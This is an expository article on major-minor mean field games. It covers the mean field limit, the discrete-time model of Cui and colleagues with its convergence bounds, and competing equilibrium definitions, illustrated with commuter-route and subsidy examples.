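# Major-minor mean field games with separable rewards and transitions

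## Games with a very large crowd and one large player

A major-minor mean field game is a mathematical model in which one large decision-maker, the major player, interacts with a crowd of small ones, the minor players. The major player affects every minor player directly. The minor players are so numerous that no single one has a noticeable effect, and they affect the major player only as a crowd. Carmona and Zhu (2014), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Players*, use banking as their motivating example, where a few banks are too big to fail and a great many small banks are affected by what the big ones do. An epidemic has the same structure if a government sets incentives while millions of people decide for themselves whether to take precautions.

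### Decisions over time, and equilibrium

The basic building block is the Markov decision process, the standard model of one decision-maker acting step by step under uncertainty. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, build it from a few ingredients. There is a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. At each time $t$ the decision-maker is in some state $x$, picks an action $u$, collects a reward $r(x,u)$ and moves at random to a new state. The transition rule $P(x'\mid x,u)$ gives the probability of each next state $x'$, and it depends on the present state and action only, not on anything earlier. For a driver the state might be the current junction, the action the road to take next, and the reward minus the time spent on it. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each time and state an action, or a probability for each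 action. The aim is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward over $T$ steps,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(x_t,u_t)\Big].$$

As long as the list of states is short, this is an easy problem, because one can work backwards. Let $V_t(x)$ be the best total that the decision-maker can still expect from state $x$ at time $t$. After the last step nothing remains to collect, so $V_T=0$, and at every earlier time

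$$V_t(x)=\max_u\Big\{r(x,u)+\sum_{x'}P(x'\mid x,u)\,V_{t+1}(x')\Big\}.$$

This is the Bellman equation. Solving it in a single pass from the last step to the first fills in a table of values, and choosing a maximising action in each cell gives an optimal policy.

Suppose several players act at once, and each player's rewards and movements depend on the others. If all players but one keep their policies fixed, they are part of the remaining player's environment, and that player again faces a Markov decision process. An optimal policy for this process is a best response to the others' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a collection of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. In an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, a player can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by doing so.

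Adding players soon makes equilibria very hard to compute, for two reasons. First, a best response may depend on where every other player is, so the Bellman table needs a row for every joint arrangement of the players. Ten states and fifty players already give $10^{50}$ arrangements. This exponential growth is the starting point of *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (2026) and of much other work on large games. Second, even if the tables were small, each player's policy in an equilibrium must be a best response to the others, and improving one player's policy can make another's worse. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, recall the standard result that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium of a game given as a plain table of payoffs is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always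 have a solution but have no known fast general method for finding it. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and computer scientists conjecture that no fast method exists for them.

### Replacing the crowd by a distribution

Mean field games deal with the size by relying on two assumptions, which Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games Beyond Perfect Homogeneity*, calls homogeneity and anonymity. Homogeneity means that all players have the same transition rule and the same rewards. Anonymity means that other players matter only through how many of them are in each state. For the fifty players above, anonymity reduces the $10^{50}$ arrangements to about 12.6 billion possible headcounts, which is still far too many to handle easily.

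As the number of players goes to infinity, the random events that affect each player separately average out. This follows from the law of large numbers, which is also why the share of heads in a million coin tosses is very close to one half. The fraction of players in each state therefore becomes predictable. The list of these fractions is called the mean field, written $\mu$, and a single player in an infinite crowd cannot change it.

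What remains is a problem about one representative player and one path of distributions $\mu_0,\mu_1,\dots$ An equilibrium is a policy and a path that satisfy two conditions. The policy must be a best response to the path, which is an ordinary Markov decision process with $\mu_t$ as a known input. And the path must be the one that the crowd really produces when everyone follows the policy:

$$\mu_{t+1}(x')=\sum_{x}\mu_t(x)\sum_u \pi_t(u\mid x)\,P(x'\mid x,u,\mu_t).$$

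This is the consistency condition. The policy and the path depend on each other, so an equilibrium is a fixed point, a policy and path that together satisfy both conditions.

*Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion* (Cabannes, Laurière and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the Pigou network, a classical example in which commuters choose between two roads. One road always takes 2 units of time. The other takes $1+2q$, where $q$ is the fraction of drivers on it. If $q$ is below one half, the second road is faster and drivers on the first want to switch; above one half, the reverse holds. Only $q=\tfrac12$ is stable. Both roads then take equally long, so each driver may as well choose by tossing a coin.

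With a finite number $N$ of drivers, tossing a coin is not quite optimal, because a driver adds to the congestion on the road they take. If the other $N-1$ drivers toss coins, a driver who takes the second road should expect a share of $\tfrac12+\tfrac1{2N}$ there, counting their own car, and so a trip of $2+\tfrac1N$. Always taking the first road instead of tossing a coin saves $\tfrac1{2N}$ on average, which is 0.05 for ten cars and 0.0005 for a thousand. So the mean field policy is an approximate equilibrium of the finite game, and the approximation improves as the crowd grows. Theorems of this kind are the main justification for mean field games. Under suitable conditions, equilibria of the finite games also converge to the mean field one, but Laurière notes that this is generally harder to prove.

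Cabannes and colleagues checked the approximation by simulation. The mean field policy was almost an equilibrium with about 20 or more cars on the two-road network, and about 30 or more on a five-road network. The running time of their fastest algorithm for the game with individual cars grew exponentially with the number of cars. The mean field calculation took the same time for any number of cars, since that number does not appear in it. They also ran it on a standard test map of Sioux Falls with 76 road links and 14,000 cars. After 100 rounds of learning, a driver could still save an average of 1.55 time units on a trip of about 27 by being the only one to change route, which is some way from an exact equilibrium. That figure is for the mean field game, and they could not compute one for the game with 14,000 separate cars.

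Yardim and colleagues prove that in some games of $H$ steps, a player can gain an amount proportional to $H$ by deviating from the mean field solution unless there are on the order of $2^H$ players. At thirty steps that is about a billion players. These are worst cases, and they arise when the transition rule depends on the population, so that a small error in the predicted crowd affects where everyone moves next and can grow at each step.

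The mean field step also does not make the fixed point easy to find. In the commuter example, if everyone expects the second road to be empty, the best response is for all of them to take it. If everyone expects that, the best response is for nobody to take it, and the calculation alternates between the two forever. Averaging over rounds makes it converge here, but not in general. Yardim and colleagues prove that computing a mean field equilibrium is PPAD-complete, and for games with a finite horizon this holds even if the transitions do not depend on the population. The tractable case they point to requires both population-independent transitions and monotonicity, which roughly means that players do worse where more of them gather. Some older traffic models have population-independent transitions, with each car advancing one road per step and being penalized for the crowding it meets. In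 the Sioux Falls model, crowding determines how long a car stays on a road, so the transitions depend on the population.

### Why one large player changes the problem

All of this relies on random effects averaging out across the crowd. Suppose instead that a city authority closes a lane of the second road on a random half of mornings and announces this before anyone leaves home. With the lane closed, the trip takes $1+4q$, so the two roads take equally long when $1+4q=2$, which gives $q=\tfrac14$. On other mornings they still take equally long at $q=\tfrac12$. The average share over all mornings is $\tfrac38$, but the share on any given morning is either $\tfrac14$ or $\tfrac12$.

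If $N$ drivers toss independent coins, the share on a road typically fluctuates by about $\tfrac{1}{2\sqrt N}$, which is 5 percentage points for a hundred drivers and 0.05 percentage points for a million. But the jump between one quarter and one half stays the same size however many drivers there are, because the closure affects all of them at once, so its effect does not average out.

The law of large numbers still holds here, but in a conditional form. Carmona and Zhu take it from a theorem of de Finetti about exchangeable random variables, whose joint probabilities don't depend on their order. As the crowd grows, its distribution converges to a conditional distribution given the information its members share, which in a game with a major player is the randomness that drives that player. In the example, someone has to treat the share as random only if they don't know which kind of morning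 it is.

In an ordinary mean field game, the players can work out the whole path of $\mu$ in advance, so a policy needs only the time and the player's own state. If the path is random, a player also benefits from knowing the current $\mu$. *Learning Discrete-Time Major-Minor Mean Field Games* (Cui, Dayanıklı et al., 2023) therefore lets policies depend on the current mean field as well. This makes computation harder, because $\mu$ varies continuously and a Bellman table has only finitely many rows.

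So far the authority has not decided anything, and the lane closures are common noise, which is randomness that affects all minor players at once. Mathematicians had already studied mean field games with common noise in their own right. Cui and colleagues give the example of cars on a road network that are all subject to the same accidents and traffic lights. They describe common noise as a major player without actions, so a model with a major player covers common noise as a special case.

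Now suppose the authority wants, say, quiet streets along the second road and can choose when to close the lane. It will respond to the traffic, and drivers will respond to what they expect it to do. A driver who considers another route can treat $q$ as given, but the authority can't, because closing the lane changes $q$. If it assumed $q$ would stay at one half, it would expect a closure to leave half the city on a road that takes 3 units, when in fact drivers would leave that road until the trip took 2 again. *Major-minor mean field games* (Delarue and Mou, 2025) identifies this dependence of the crowd on the major player's strategy as what makes these games harder than games with common noise. The definition of equilibrium in *Lipschitz solutions to mean field games with a major player and applications* (2026) includes the same asymmetry between the major player and the crowd. Definitions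 in the literature differ on how much of the crowd's reaction the major player should anticipate, and more than one answer is reasonable.

### Where the model came from

Two groups developed mean field games independently in the mid-2000s. Lasry and Lions (2007), in *Mean field games*, took the name from statistical physics, where a "mean field" represents the combined effect of very many particles, and worked through three examples from economics and finance. In an earlier note, they had derived the mean field equations rigorously from the equilibria of $N$-player games. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large population stochastic dynamic games*, approached the subject from control engineering, with large communication networks in mind. They reached the same two conditions, individual optimality and consistency with the mass, under the name Nash certainty equivalence.

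The major player was added to the theory a few years later. Firoozi (2020), in *LQG Mean Field Games with a Major Agent*, credits the idea to a 2010 paper by Minyi Huang, one of the three engineers, who worked with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Most of the theory since then has been in continuous time. Huang (2012), in *Mean Field Stochastic Games with Discrete States and Mixed Players*, is an early exception. In that model, a major player and many minor players each have a Markov decision process. Their transition laws do not depend on the other players, but their costs depend on the distribution of the minor players. Cui and colleagues (AAAI 2024) gave the first general discrete-time version with a learning algorithm, in which all rewards and transitions may depend on the mean field.

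A game is separable if each player's reward is the sum of one term containing the player's own action and another containing the mean field, and if no transition rule depends on the mean field. Cui and colleagues' proof that their algorithm converges applies only to separable games that also satisfy monotonicity and one further condition on how changes in the major player's policy affect the minor players.

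## The model: two kinds of player, their states, transitions and rewards

The general model of Cui and colleagues has one major player, $N$ minor players and a fixed number $T$ of time steps. Each minor player has a state $x$ from a finite set $\mathcal X$ and at every step picks an action $u$ from a finite set $\mathcal U$. The major player has finite sets of its own, $\mathcal X^0$ and $\mathcal U^0$, for its state $x^0$ and its action $u^0$. (The zero is a label, not a power.) With finitely many minor players, the mean field is a list of headcounts divided by $N$,

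$$\mu^N_t(x)=\frac{\text{number of minor players in state }x\text{ at time }t}{N}.$$

All players act at the same moment. A minor player picks $u$ with probability $\pi_t(u\mid x,x^0,\mu)$, and the major player picks $u^0$ with probability $\pi^0_t(u^0\mid x^0,\mu)$. So a minor player sees the major player's present state but not its present action, and the major player sees how many minor players are in each state but not which ones. Then every state changes at random:

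$$x_{t+1}\sim P(\,\cdot\mid x_t,u_t,x^0_t,u^0_t,\mu_t),\qquad x^0_{t+1}\sim P^0(\,\cdot\mid x^0_t,u^0_t,\mu_t).$$

At each step a minor player collects $r(x,u,x^0,u^0,\mu)$ and the major player collects $r^0(x^0,u^0,\mu)$. Each wants the largest expected total.

The commuters and the city authority fit this form if one step is one morning. A commuter's state is the road they are on today, and their action is the road they will take tomorrow. The authority's state is whether the lane is open or closed, and its action is an order to open or close the lane for tomorrow. Suppose the road crew carries out an order with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the lane as it is. A commuter's reward is minus their travel time, which depends on the road, the lane and the share of commuters on the second road. The authority's reward could be minus that share, with a further 0.1 subtracted every morning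 the lane is closed.

| From | To | Through |
|---|---|---|
| Major player | Each minor player | $x^0$ and $u^0$ in $P$ and $r$; $x^0$ in $\pi$ |
| Crowd | Each minor player | $\mu$ in $P$, $r$ and $\pi$ |
| Crowd | Major player | $\mu$ in $P^0$, $r^0$ and $\pi^0$ |
| One minor player | Anyone else | its share $1/N$ of $\mu$, which vanishes in the limit |

The minor players' actions do not appear in the major player's transition rule or reward, so they affect the major player only after they have changed the distribution of minor players' states. Cui and colleagues note that the model extends to several major players, an infinite horizon with discounting, and several types of minor player, the last because a player's type can be part of its state.

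The policies have to depend on the mean field because the major player's state does not determine where the crowd is. Suppose drivers change roads only slowly. On the first morning after a long closure, the second road is still nearly empty, and after a month without closures it is as full as usual. The lane is open on both mornings, so a driver can distinguish them only by knowing $\mu$. Guo and Laurière point out that this is a practical drawback, because someone has to supply each player with information about the whole population. Ordinary mean field games need only simpler policies, called decentralized, that do not use this information.

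### From N players to a random path

Fix a policy $\pi$ for all minor players and a policy $\pi^0$ for the major player. Once all the states and actions at time $t$ are given, the minor players' next states are independent random draws. The share of players who end up in state $x'$ therefore fluctuates around its expected value by an amount of order $1/\sqrt N$. In the limit the fluctuation disappears and the next mean field equals the expected one:

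$$\mu_{t+1}=T^\pi_t(x^0_t,u^0_t,\mu_t),\qquad T^\pi_t(x^0,u^0,\mu)(x')=\sum_x\mu(x)\sum_u\pi_t(u\mid x,x^0,\mu)\,P(x'\mid x,u,x^0,u^0,\mu).$$

The operator $T^\pi_t$ (distinct from the horizon $T$) is deterministic. It is the consistency condition of an ordinary mean field game, with the major player's state and action as extra inputs. But these inputs are random, so the path of $\mu$ is random too.

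Suppose that drivers choose the second road for tomorrow with probability $\tfrac12$ if the lane is open today and $\tfrac14$ if it is closed. Then $T^\pi$ gives a share of $\tfrac12$ after an open morning and $\tfrac14$ after a closed one. Suppose also that the lane starts open with half the drivers on each road, and that the authority orders a closure. On the second morning, the share on the second road is $\tfrac12$ for certain, and the lane is closed with probability 0.9. On the third morning, the share is $\tfrac14$ with probability 0.9 and $\tfrac12$ with probability 0.1, depending only on what the crew did on the first night.

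For a fixed $\pi$ and a fixed starting distribution, $\mu_t$ is a function of the major player's past states and actions, so it can take only finitely many values. The number of values can be large, though. If the major player has two states and two actions, there are $4^{10}$, or about a million, possible histories after ten steps.

### Two decision problems

In the limit, one minor player can switch to another policy $\hat\pi$ without changing $\mu$. The player faces a Markov decision process whose state is the triple $(x,x^0,\mu)$. Writing $\mu'$ for $T^\pi_t(x^0,u^0,\mu)$, the best expected total from time $t$ on satisfies

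$$V_t(x,x^0,\mu)=\max_u\,\mathbb E\big[r(x,u,x^0,u^0,\mu)+V_{t+1}(x',x^{0\prime},\mu')\big].$$

The expectation is over the next states $x'$ and $x^{0\prime}$, which follow the rules $P$ and $P^0$, and over the major player's current action $u^0$, which follows $\pi^0$ and which the minor player does not know. The major player's state is the pair $(x^0,\mu)$, and its equation averages only over its own next state:

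$$V^0_t(x^0,\mu)=\max_{u^0}\,\mathbb E\big[r^0(x^0,u^0,\mu)+V^0_{t+1}(x^{0\prime},\mu')\big].$$

The important difference is that $\mu'$ depends on the major player's action $u^0$ but not on the minor player's action $u$. The major player's payoff therefore has to be a function of the crowd's policy, not of a fixed path of mean fields. Laurière observes that this remains true even if only the major player's state, and not its action, enters the minor players' dynamics. The action still affects the major player's state, which in turn affects the crowd.

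Let $J(\hat\pi,\pi,\pi^0)$ be the expected total reward of a minor player who uses $\hat\pi$ while the rest of the crowd uses $\pi$ and the major player uses $\pi^0$, and let $J^0(\pi,\pi^0)$ be the major player's expected total reward. A major-minor equilibrium is a pair $(\pi,\pi^0)$ in which $\pi$ maximizes $J(\,\cdot\,,\pi,\pi^0)$ and $\pi^0$ maximizes $J^0(\pi,\,\cdot\,)$. In this definition, the crowd keeps its policy $\pi$ when the major player deviates and responds only as $\pi$ prescribes. Other notions of equilibrium differ in how the crowd responds to such a deviation.

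Exploitability measures how far a pair is from equilibrium. There is one number for each kind of player:

$$\mathcal E(\pi,\pi^0)=\max_{\hat\pi}J(\hat\pi,\pi,\pi^0)-J(\pi,\pi,\pi^0),\qquad \mathcal E^0(\pi,\pi^0)=\max_{\hat\pi^0}J^0(\pi,\hat\pi^0)-J^0(\pi,\pi^0).$$

Both are zero exactly at an equilibrium, and the pair is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium if neither exceeds $\varepsilon$. *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (2026) traces the idea of an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium to the economist Radner.

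Suppose, for example, that the authority closes the lane every morning and all drivers toss coins regardless. The second road then takes 3 units and the first takes 2. A driver who always takes the first road saves half a unit a morning on average, and the total saving over the game is the minor exploitability. The authority also makes a mistake, since it loses 0.1 a morning on closures that have no effect on these drivers. If the drivers instead used the policy with probabilities $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac14$, a closure would lower the share on the second road by a quarter. Keeping the lane closed would then be worth its cost, and the authority's policy would be a best response.

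### What the limit guarantees about the finite game

Cui and colleagues prove that the limit game is informative about games with a large but finite number of players, say ten thousand, under three continuity assumptions. They assume that the transition rules $P$ and $P^0$ are Lipschitz, that the rewards are Lipschitz, and that all admissible policies are Lipschitz with a common constant. A function is Lipschitz with constant $L$ if changing its input by a distance $d$ changes its output by at most $Ld$. They measure the distance between two distributions by adding up the absolute differences between the shares in each state, so moving a tenth of the crowd from one state to another changes the distribution by a distance of 0.2.

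Let one minor player use any admissible policy $\hat\pi$ while everyone else uses $\pi$ and $\pi^0$. The theorem states that for every time $t$ and every Lipschitz function $f$ of that player's state and action, the major player's state and action, and the mean field,

$$\Big|\,\mathbb E\big[f(x^{1,N}_t,u^{1,N}_t,x^{0,N}_t,u^{0,N}_t,\mu^N_t)\big]-\mathbb E\big[f(x_t,u_t,x^0_t,u^0_t,\mu_t)\big]\Big|=\mathcal O(1/\sqrt N).$$

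The bound is uniform over all admissible policies and all $f$ with the same Lipschitz constant. The policies do not have to be in equilibrium, so the result also applies when the major player commits to a policy in advance.

The proof is by induction on time. At time 0, the claim follows from the law of large numbers. For the step from $t$ to $t+1$, the minor players' next states are independent given everyone's states and actions at time $t$, so in each state the new share of players differs from its expected value by at most $2/\sqrt N$ on average. The expected value is $T^\pi_t(x^0_t,u^0_t,\mu^N_t)$, up to terms of order $1/N$ that come from the one deviating player. Replacing the new crowd with the output of $T^\pi_t$ therefore introduces an error of order $1/\sqrt N$. Because the policies are Lipschitz, the replacement also changes the probabilities of the next actions by at most that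 order. This leaves the expectation of a function of the variables at time $t$. The function is again Lipschitz, with a larger constant, so the induction hypothesis applies.

An equilibrium $(\pi,\pi^0)$ of the limit game is an approximate equilibrium of the finite game. Suppose a minor player in the finite game deviates from $\pi$ to $\hat\pi$. By the theorem, the deviator's payoff is within order $1/\sqrt N$ of the payoff from $\hat\pi$ in the limit game, which is at most the payoff from $\pi$ there. The payoff from $\pi$ in the limit game is also within order $1/\sqrt N$ of its payoff in the finite game, so the deviator gains at most order $1/\sqrt N$. The same argument works for the major player.

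An equilibrium of the limit game is guaranteed to give an approximate equilibrium of the finite game, but the finite game may have other equilibria, including some in which identical minor players use different policies. Guo and Laurière cite counterexamples by Doncel and colleagues (2019), in ordinary mean field games, in which equilibria of the finite games do not converge to mean field equilibria.

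### Why the convergence is only in distribution

The theorem compares expected values. It does not show that $\mu^N_t$ itself gets close to $\mu_t$, as happens in ordinary mean field games, where $\mu_t$ is a fixed list of numbers.

The commuter example shows why the shares in the finite game need not converge to those in the limit game. If the two games are played separately, each with its own road crew, then with probability $2\times0.9\times0.1=0.18$ one crew closes the lane on the first night and the other fails to. On the third morning, the shares on the second road then differ by about a quarter, however many drivers there are. Only the probability of each outcome converges. As $N$ grows, the share in the finite game is near $\tfrac14$ with probability close to 0.9 and near $\tfrac12$ with probability close to 0.1. Expected rewards depend only on such probabilities, so this weaker kind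 of convergence is enough for the equilibrium result.

Giving both games the same crew would remove the discrepancy in this example, but in general would only make such discrepancies rarer. The major player's moves in the finite game depend on $\mu^N$, so a slightly different distribution of minor players will occasionally change the outcome of a random choice.

### How many players the guarantee needs

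A rate of $1/\sqrt N$ describes what happens as $N$ grows while the number of steps stays fixed. The constant in front of it can be enormous. In Cui and colleagues' proof, the operator $T^\pi$ has Lipschitz constant

$$L_T=|\mathcal X|\,\big(L_P+|\mathcal U|\,(L_\Pi+|\mathcal X|)\big),$$

where $L_P$ and $L_\Pi$ are the constants of the minor players' transition rule and policies, and $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal U|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The error bound grows by at least this factor at each step. Two states and two actions already give $L_T\ge8$, and $8^{10}$ is more than a billion. This is a crude bound, and the authors' simulations of games with 100 to 300 steps came out far better than it would suggest.

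Still, some exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case. The evidence comes from Yardim and colleagues, who study games without a major player. These are a special case of the general model, in which $x^0$ and $u^0$ have no effect. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the difference between two crowds, and let $H$ be the number of steps. If $L=1$, they bound the exploitability of the mean field policy in the finite game by a quantity of order $H^3/\sqrt N$. Doubling the horizon then calls for at most 64 times as many players for the same bound. For $L>1$ the bound is of order

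$$\frac{H^2\,(L^H-1)}{(L-1)\sqrt N},$$

and with $L=2$ each additional step calls for about four times as many players.

Their worst case, which requires on the order of $2^H$ players, comes from an explicit game with six states and two actions. Players alternate between two sides, left and right, and a set of intermediate states. The probability of ending up on a given side rises steeply with the share of players who came from it. In the limit of infinitely many players, the split between the sides is always exactly even. In a finite game, it is almost never exactly even, and each two-step round trip multiplies the imbalance by about five. With 10,000 players, the imbalance typically starts at half a percentage point, grows to 2.5 points after one round trip and 12.5 after two, and after the third everyone is on the same side. From then on, the mean field policy, which chooses both actions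 equally often, loses a fixed amount per round.

The finite game is not especially hard. Yardim and colleagues note that it has another, simpler policy, the same at every step, under which a player can gain at most order $(\log N)^2/H$ per step by deviating. The mean field calculation does not produce this policy.

A similar result holds for games with no final step, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. For discount factors $\gamma$ between about 0.71 and 1, there are games in which the possible gain shrinks no faster than $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$. At $\gamma=0.9$ the exponent is about 0.15, so halving the gain takes roughly 96 times as many players, compared with four times as many at the usual rate.

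Yardim and colleagues point out that if the transition rule does not depend on the population, $T^\pi$ is multiplication by a fixed matrix of probabilities, which never increases the difference between two distributions. But their policies depend only on time and the player's own state. Policies that also depend on $\mu$, as in the major-minor model, can make the system unstable again. Suppose players can move freely between two places, and each chooses the first with probability $\tfrac12+5(s-\tfrac12)$, cut off at 0 and 1, where $s$ is the share of players there now. The transition rule does not depend on the population, but an imbalance still grows fivefold at every step until it reaches the cutoff. Such a policy need not be part of any equilibrium, but it is Lipschitz, so the $1/\sqrt N$ theorem covers it, with a constant that grows exponentially with the horizon.

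### Jumps in the best response, and whether an equilibrium exists

The assumption that policies are Lipschitz is restrictive, because best responses typically have thresholds. The player picks whichever action has the higher value, so the choice jumps where two values cross. For example, a driver who expects the second road to be faster whenever fewer than half the drivers are on it should take it with probability 1 when the fraction is just below one half and with probability 0 when it is just above. The proof fails at such a jump because replacing $\mu^N$ by a nearby distribution, however close, can change the action of the entire crowd.

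Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the policies their algorithm finds are only piecewise Lipschitz, and they leave a theory for such policies to future work. The guarantee also covers only deviations to other Lipschitz policies, so it does not rule out that a player could gain more from a policy with a sharp threshold.

They also leave open whether a major-minor equilibrium exists when policies depend on the random mean field. Existence proofs for games usually rely on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which needs a compact set of policies and best responses that form convex sets and vary upper hemicontinuously. The set of arbitrary functions of $\mu$ is too large for this. Requiring policies to be Lipschitz in $\mu$ makes the set compact, but then the Bellman equation no longer gives the best response, because the policy that solves it usually has jumps.

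One way around this is to let policies depend on the major player's past states and actions instead of $\mu$. There are finitely many such histories, so the policies form a finite-dimensional set, each player faces a finite decision problem, and the standard argument should work if the rules and rewards are continuous in $\mu$. However, the policy tables grow exponentially with the number of steps. Cui and colleagues suggest that existence might be easier to prove for policies that ignore the mean field, but point out that dynamic programming produces policies that depend on the full state of the game, including $\mu$. They recommend computing a candidate and checking its exploitability.

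More recent papers prove that equilibria exist in related models. In *Discrete-Time Mean Field Type Games*, Lambrecht and Laurière (2025) prove existence for an infinite-horizon discounted game that allows common noise and policies that depend on the mean field. Their players are large teams whose members cooperate. The proof relies on treating each team as a single player whose state is a distribution, and on letting these players randomize. The major player's problem here is similar, but the minor players are selfish and do not act as a single decision-maker. In continuous time, Delarue and Mou prove existence for games with major and minor players if the noise acting on the major player is strong enough.

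*Major-Minor Mean Field Game of Stopping* (2025) studies games in which each player only decides when to stop. It seeks a fixed point in the distribution of the minor players conditional on the major player's information. Conditioning needs care in fixed-point arguments because a conditional distribution can jump as the probability of the event being conditioned on falls to zero. The paper illustrates the role of conditioning with a small game in which the major player is indifferent between stopping at time 1 and at time 2. Laurière's 2025 overview describes the theory of major-minor games in general as still incomplete.

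## What counts as an equilibrium when one player can move the crowd

If the major player does something new, the crowd may respond, so a definition of equilibrium has to specify what response the major player expects. Mathematicians have specified this response in at least four ways, and in some games the choice of specification determines what the major player does.

### A subsidy for one of two places

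Suppose that each minor player picks one of two places, A or B, and that each place costs its own share of the crowd. The major player can subsidise A, which pays everyone there 0.4. Let $p$ be the share of players at A, and let $s$ be 1 if there is a subsidy and 0 if not. A minor player then gets

$$0.4\,s-p\ \text{ at A},\qquad -(1-p)\ \text{ at B}.$$

The crowd is in equilibrium when the two are equal, which happens at $p=0.5+0.2\,s$. The share at A is 0.5 without the subsidy and 0.7 with it. This is the only equilibrium for each $s$, since players would move to A if the share there were lower and away from A if it were higher.

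The major player's payoff is $10p-s$, where $p$ is the share at A and $s$ is 1 if it subsidises and 0 otherwise. It gets 5 without the subsidy and 6 with it. The minor players also do better with the subsidy, getting $-0.3$ each instead of $-0.5$. But the major player reaches the subsidised equilibrium only under some assumptions about how the crowd responds.

### Taking the crowd's path as given

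The simplest method treats the major player like everyone else. It fixes a random path of the mean field, lets the major player and a representative minor player each optimise against that path, and requires their policies to produce the same path. Delarue and Mou trace this method to Huang's first paper on major players and to later extensions, including the non-linear one in Nourian and Caines (2012), *ε-Nash Mean Field Game Theory for Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamical Systems*.

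In the subsidy example, the major player compares $10p-1$ with $10p$ for the same $p$, so it never subsidises. The crowd settles at 0.5, as the major player predicted, and the payoff is 5. But if people can see the subsidy before they choose, the major player is wrong about what would happen if it subsidised.

Carmona and Zhu show that a larger crowd does not remove this kind of error. In their example the minor players gain nothing by acting, so they only drift:

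$$dX^0=(a\bar X+b\,u^0)\,dt+D_0\,dW^0,\qquad dX=c\,X^0\,dt+D\,dW.$$

Here $X^0$ is the major player's position, $X$ a minor player's, $\bar X$ the average position of the crowd and $u^0$ the major player's action. The $dW$ terms are independent random shocks. The major player is penalized for being away from zero and for acting. If $a$ and $c$ are positive, the crowd drifts in the direction of the major player's position and then pushes the major player further from zero.

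A two-step example shows the difference between a major player who anticipates the crowd's response and one who takes the crowd's position as given. The major player starts at 1 and moves to $x$, at a cost of $(1-x)^2$. The crowd then drifts to $x$ too, which pushes the major player to $2x$. Being away from zero costs $x^2+(2x)^2$, so the total cost is $(1-x)^2+5x^2$. A major player who anticipates this minimises the total at $x=\tfrac16$, where it is about 0.83. One who takes the crowd's position $y$ as given minimises $(1-x)^2+x^2+(x+y)^2$, and setting $y=x$ afterwards gives $x=\tfrac14$ and a cost of 0.875. This player moves too little because it overlooks that moving closer to zero also brings the crowd closer.

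With $N$ minor players, the crowd's average position follows the major player in the same way for every $N$, so $\tfrac16$ stays the right choice. Carmona and Zhu prove the corresponding result for their continuous-time example, where the equilibria of the finite games converge to the solution in which the major player allows for its effect on the crowd. If the major player takes the crowd's path as given, it chooses a different control.

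Nourian and Caines prove that the simple method gives an approximate Nash equilibrium of the finite game, with an error of order $1/\sqrt N$, if the major player affects the minor players' costs but not their dynamics. Their minor players act on their own state and on the random shocks that have hit the major player, not on what the major player has done. A deviation by the major player therefore changes neither the minor players' actions nor the way their states move, so the crowd's path stays fixed.

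### Plans that depend only on the noise

Carmona and Zhu's own solution is an open-loop Nash equilibrium, in which each player's plan sets its actions based on the random shocks so far, not on what anyone has done. A minor player's plan uses its own shocks and the major player's, while the major player's plan uses only its own, because the minor players' shocks average out. If the major player deviates, the shocks stay the same, so every minor player takes the same actions as before. The minor players' states can still change if the major player's state enters their dynamics, as it does in the drifting example.

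To find such an equilibrium, Carmona and Zhu fix a path $\mu$ that depends only on the major player's shocks and set up a game between the major player and one representative minor player. The game uses two copies of the system. In the first, the crowd is the conditional distribution of the representative player's state given the major player's shocks, so it changes when the major player's action changes that state. The major player's cost is computed from this copy. The minor player's cost is computed from the second copy, where the crowd is the fixed path $\mu$, because a minor player can't move the crowd. Carmona and Zhu then require $\mu$ to equal the conditional distribution generated by a Nash equilibrium of this two-player game.

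Carmona and Zhu take a probabilistic approach, working directly with the random paths of the players' states, where earlier authors had solved equations for the value of every possible state. Their main tool is Pontryagin's maximum principle, which attaches to each state a second variable measuring how much a small change in that state would add to future costs. At each moment the best action balances its immediate cost against its effect on the states, weighted by these variables. The states run forward from known starting values and the second variables run backward from a condition at the final time, so the two have to be solved together. Carmona and Zhu had to extend the principle because the major player's problem contains the distribution of one of the states it controls.

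They solve the resulting system for linear dynamics and quadratic costs. They also prove that a solution gives an approximate equilibrium of the finite game for both the major and minor players. The error is at most of order $N^{-1/(d+4)}$, where $d$ is the dimension of a minor player's state. This rate is slow. With $d=1$, halving the bound requires 32 times as many players.

The subsidy example has no random shocks, so an open-loop plan for a minor player is just a choice of A or B. The share at A does not respond to $s$, even if everyone can see the subsidy, because an open-loop plan cannot use that information. The major player therefore does not subsidise, and the payoff is 5.

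### Policies that react to the current state

A closed-loop policy prescribes actions as a function of the states a player observes, so minor players who keep their policy may still act differently when the major player deviates. Carmona and Wang (2016), in *An Alternative Approach to Mean Field Game with Major and Minor Players*, present the open-loop and closed-loop versions side by side, along with a Markovian version in which policies use only the current states.

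Their linear model shows what changes between the versions. With single numbers in place of matrices, the average state $m$ of the crowd follows

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=(L+F)\,m+B\,\bar\alpha+G\,x^0,$$

where $\bar\alpha$ is the minor players' average action, $x^0$ is the major player's state, and the other letters are constants. In the open-loop game the major player takes $\bar\alpha$ as given, so raising $x^0$ by one unit raises the growth rate of $m$ by $G$. In the closed-loop game each minor player's action contains a term $\varphi_2x^0$, where $\varphi_2$ is the strength of the reaction to the major player's state, and the effect becomes $G+B\varphi_2$. A major player who takes the crowd's path as given would put the effect at zero. In the subsidy example there is no direct effect like $G$, and the whole response of 0.2 comes from players who see the subsidy and choose differently.

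Laurière notes that open-loop and closed-loop Markovian policies usually lead to the same equilibria in ordinary mean field games. This is because no player can provoke a reaction. Carmona and Wang find that the equilibria do not seem to coincide once there is a major player.

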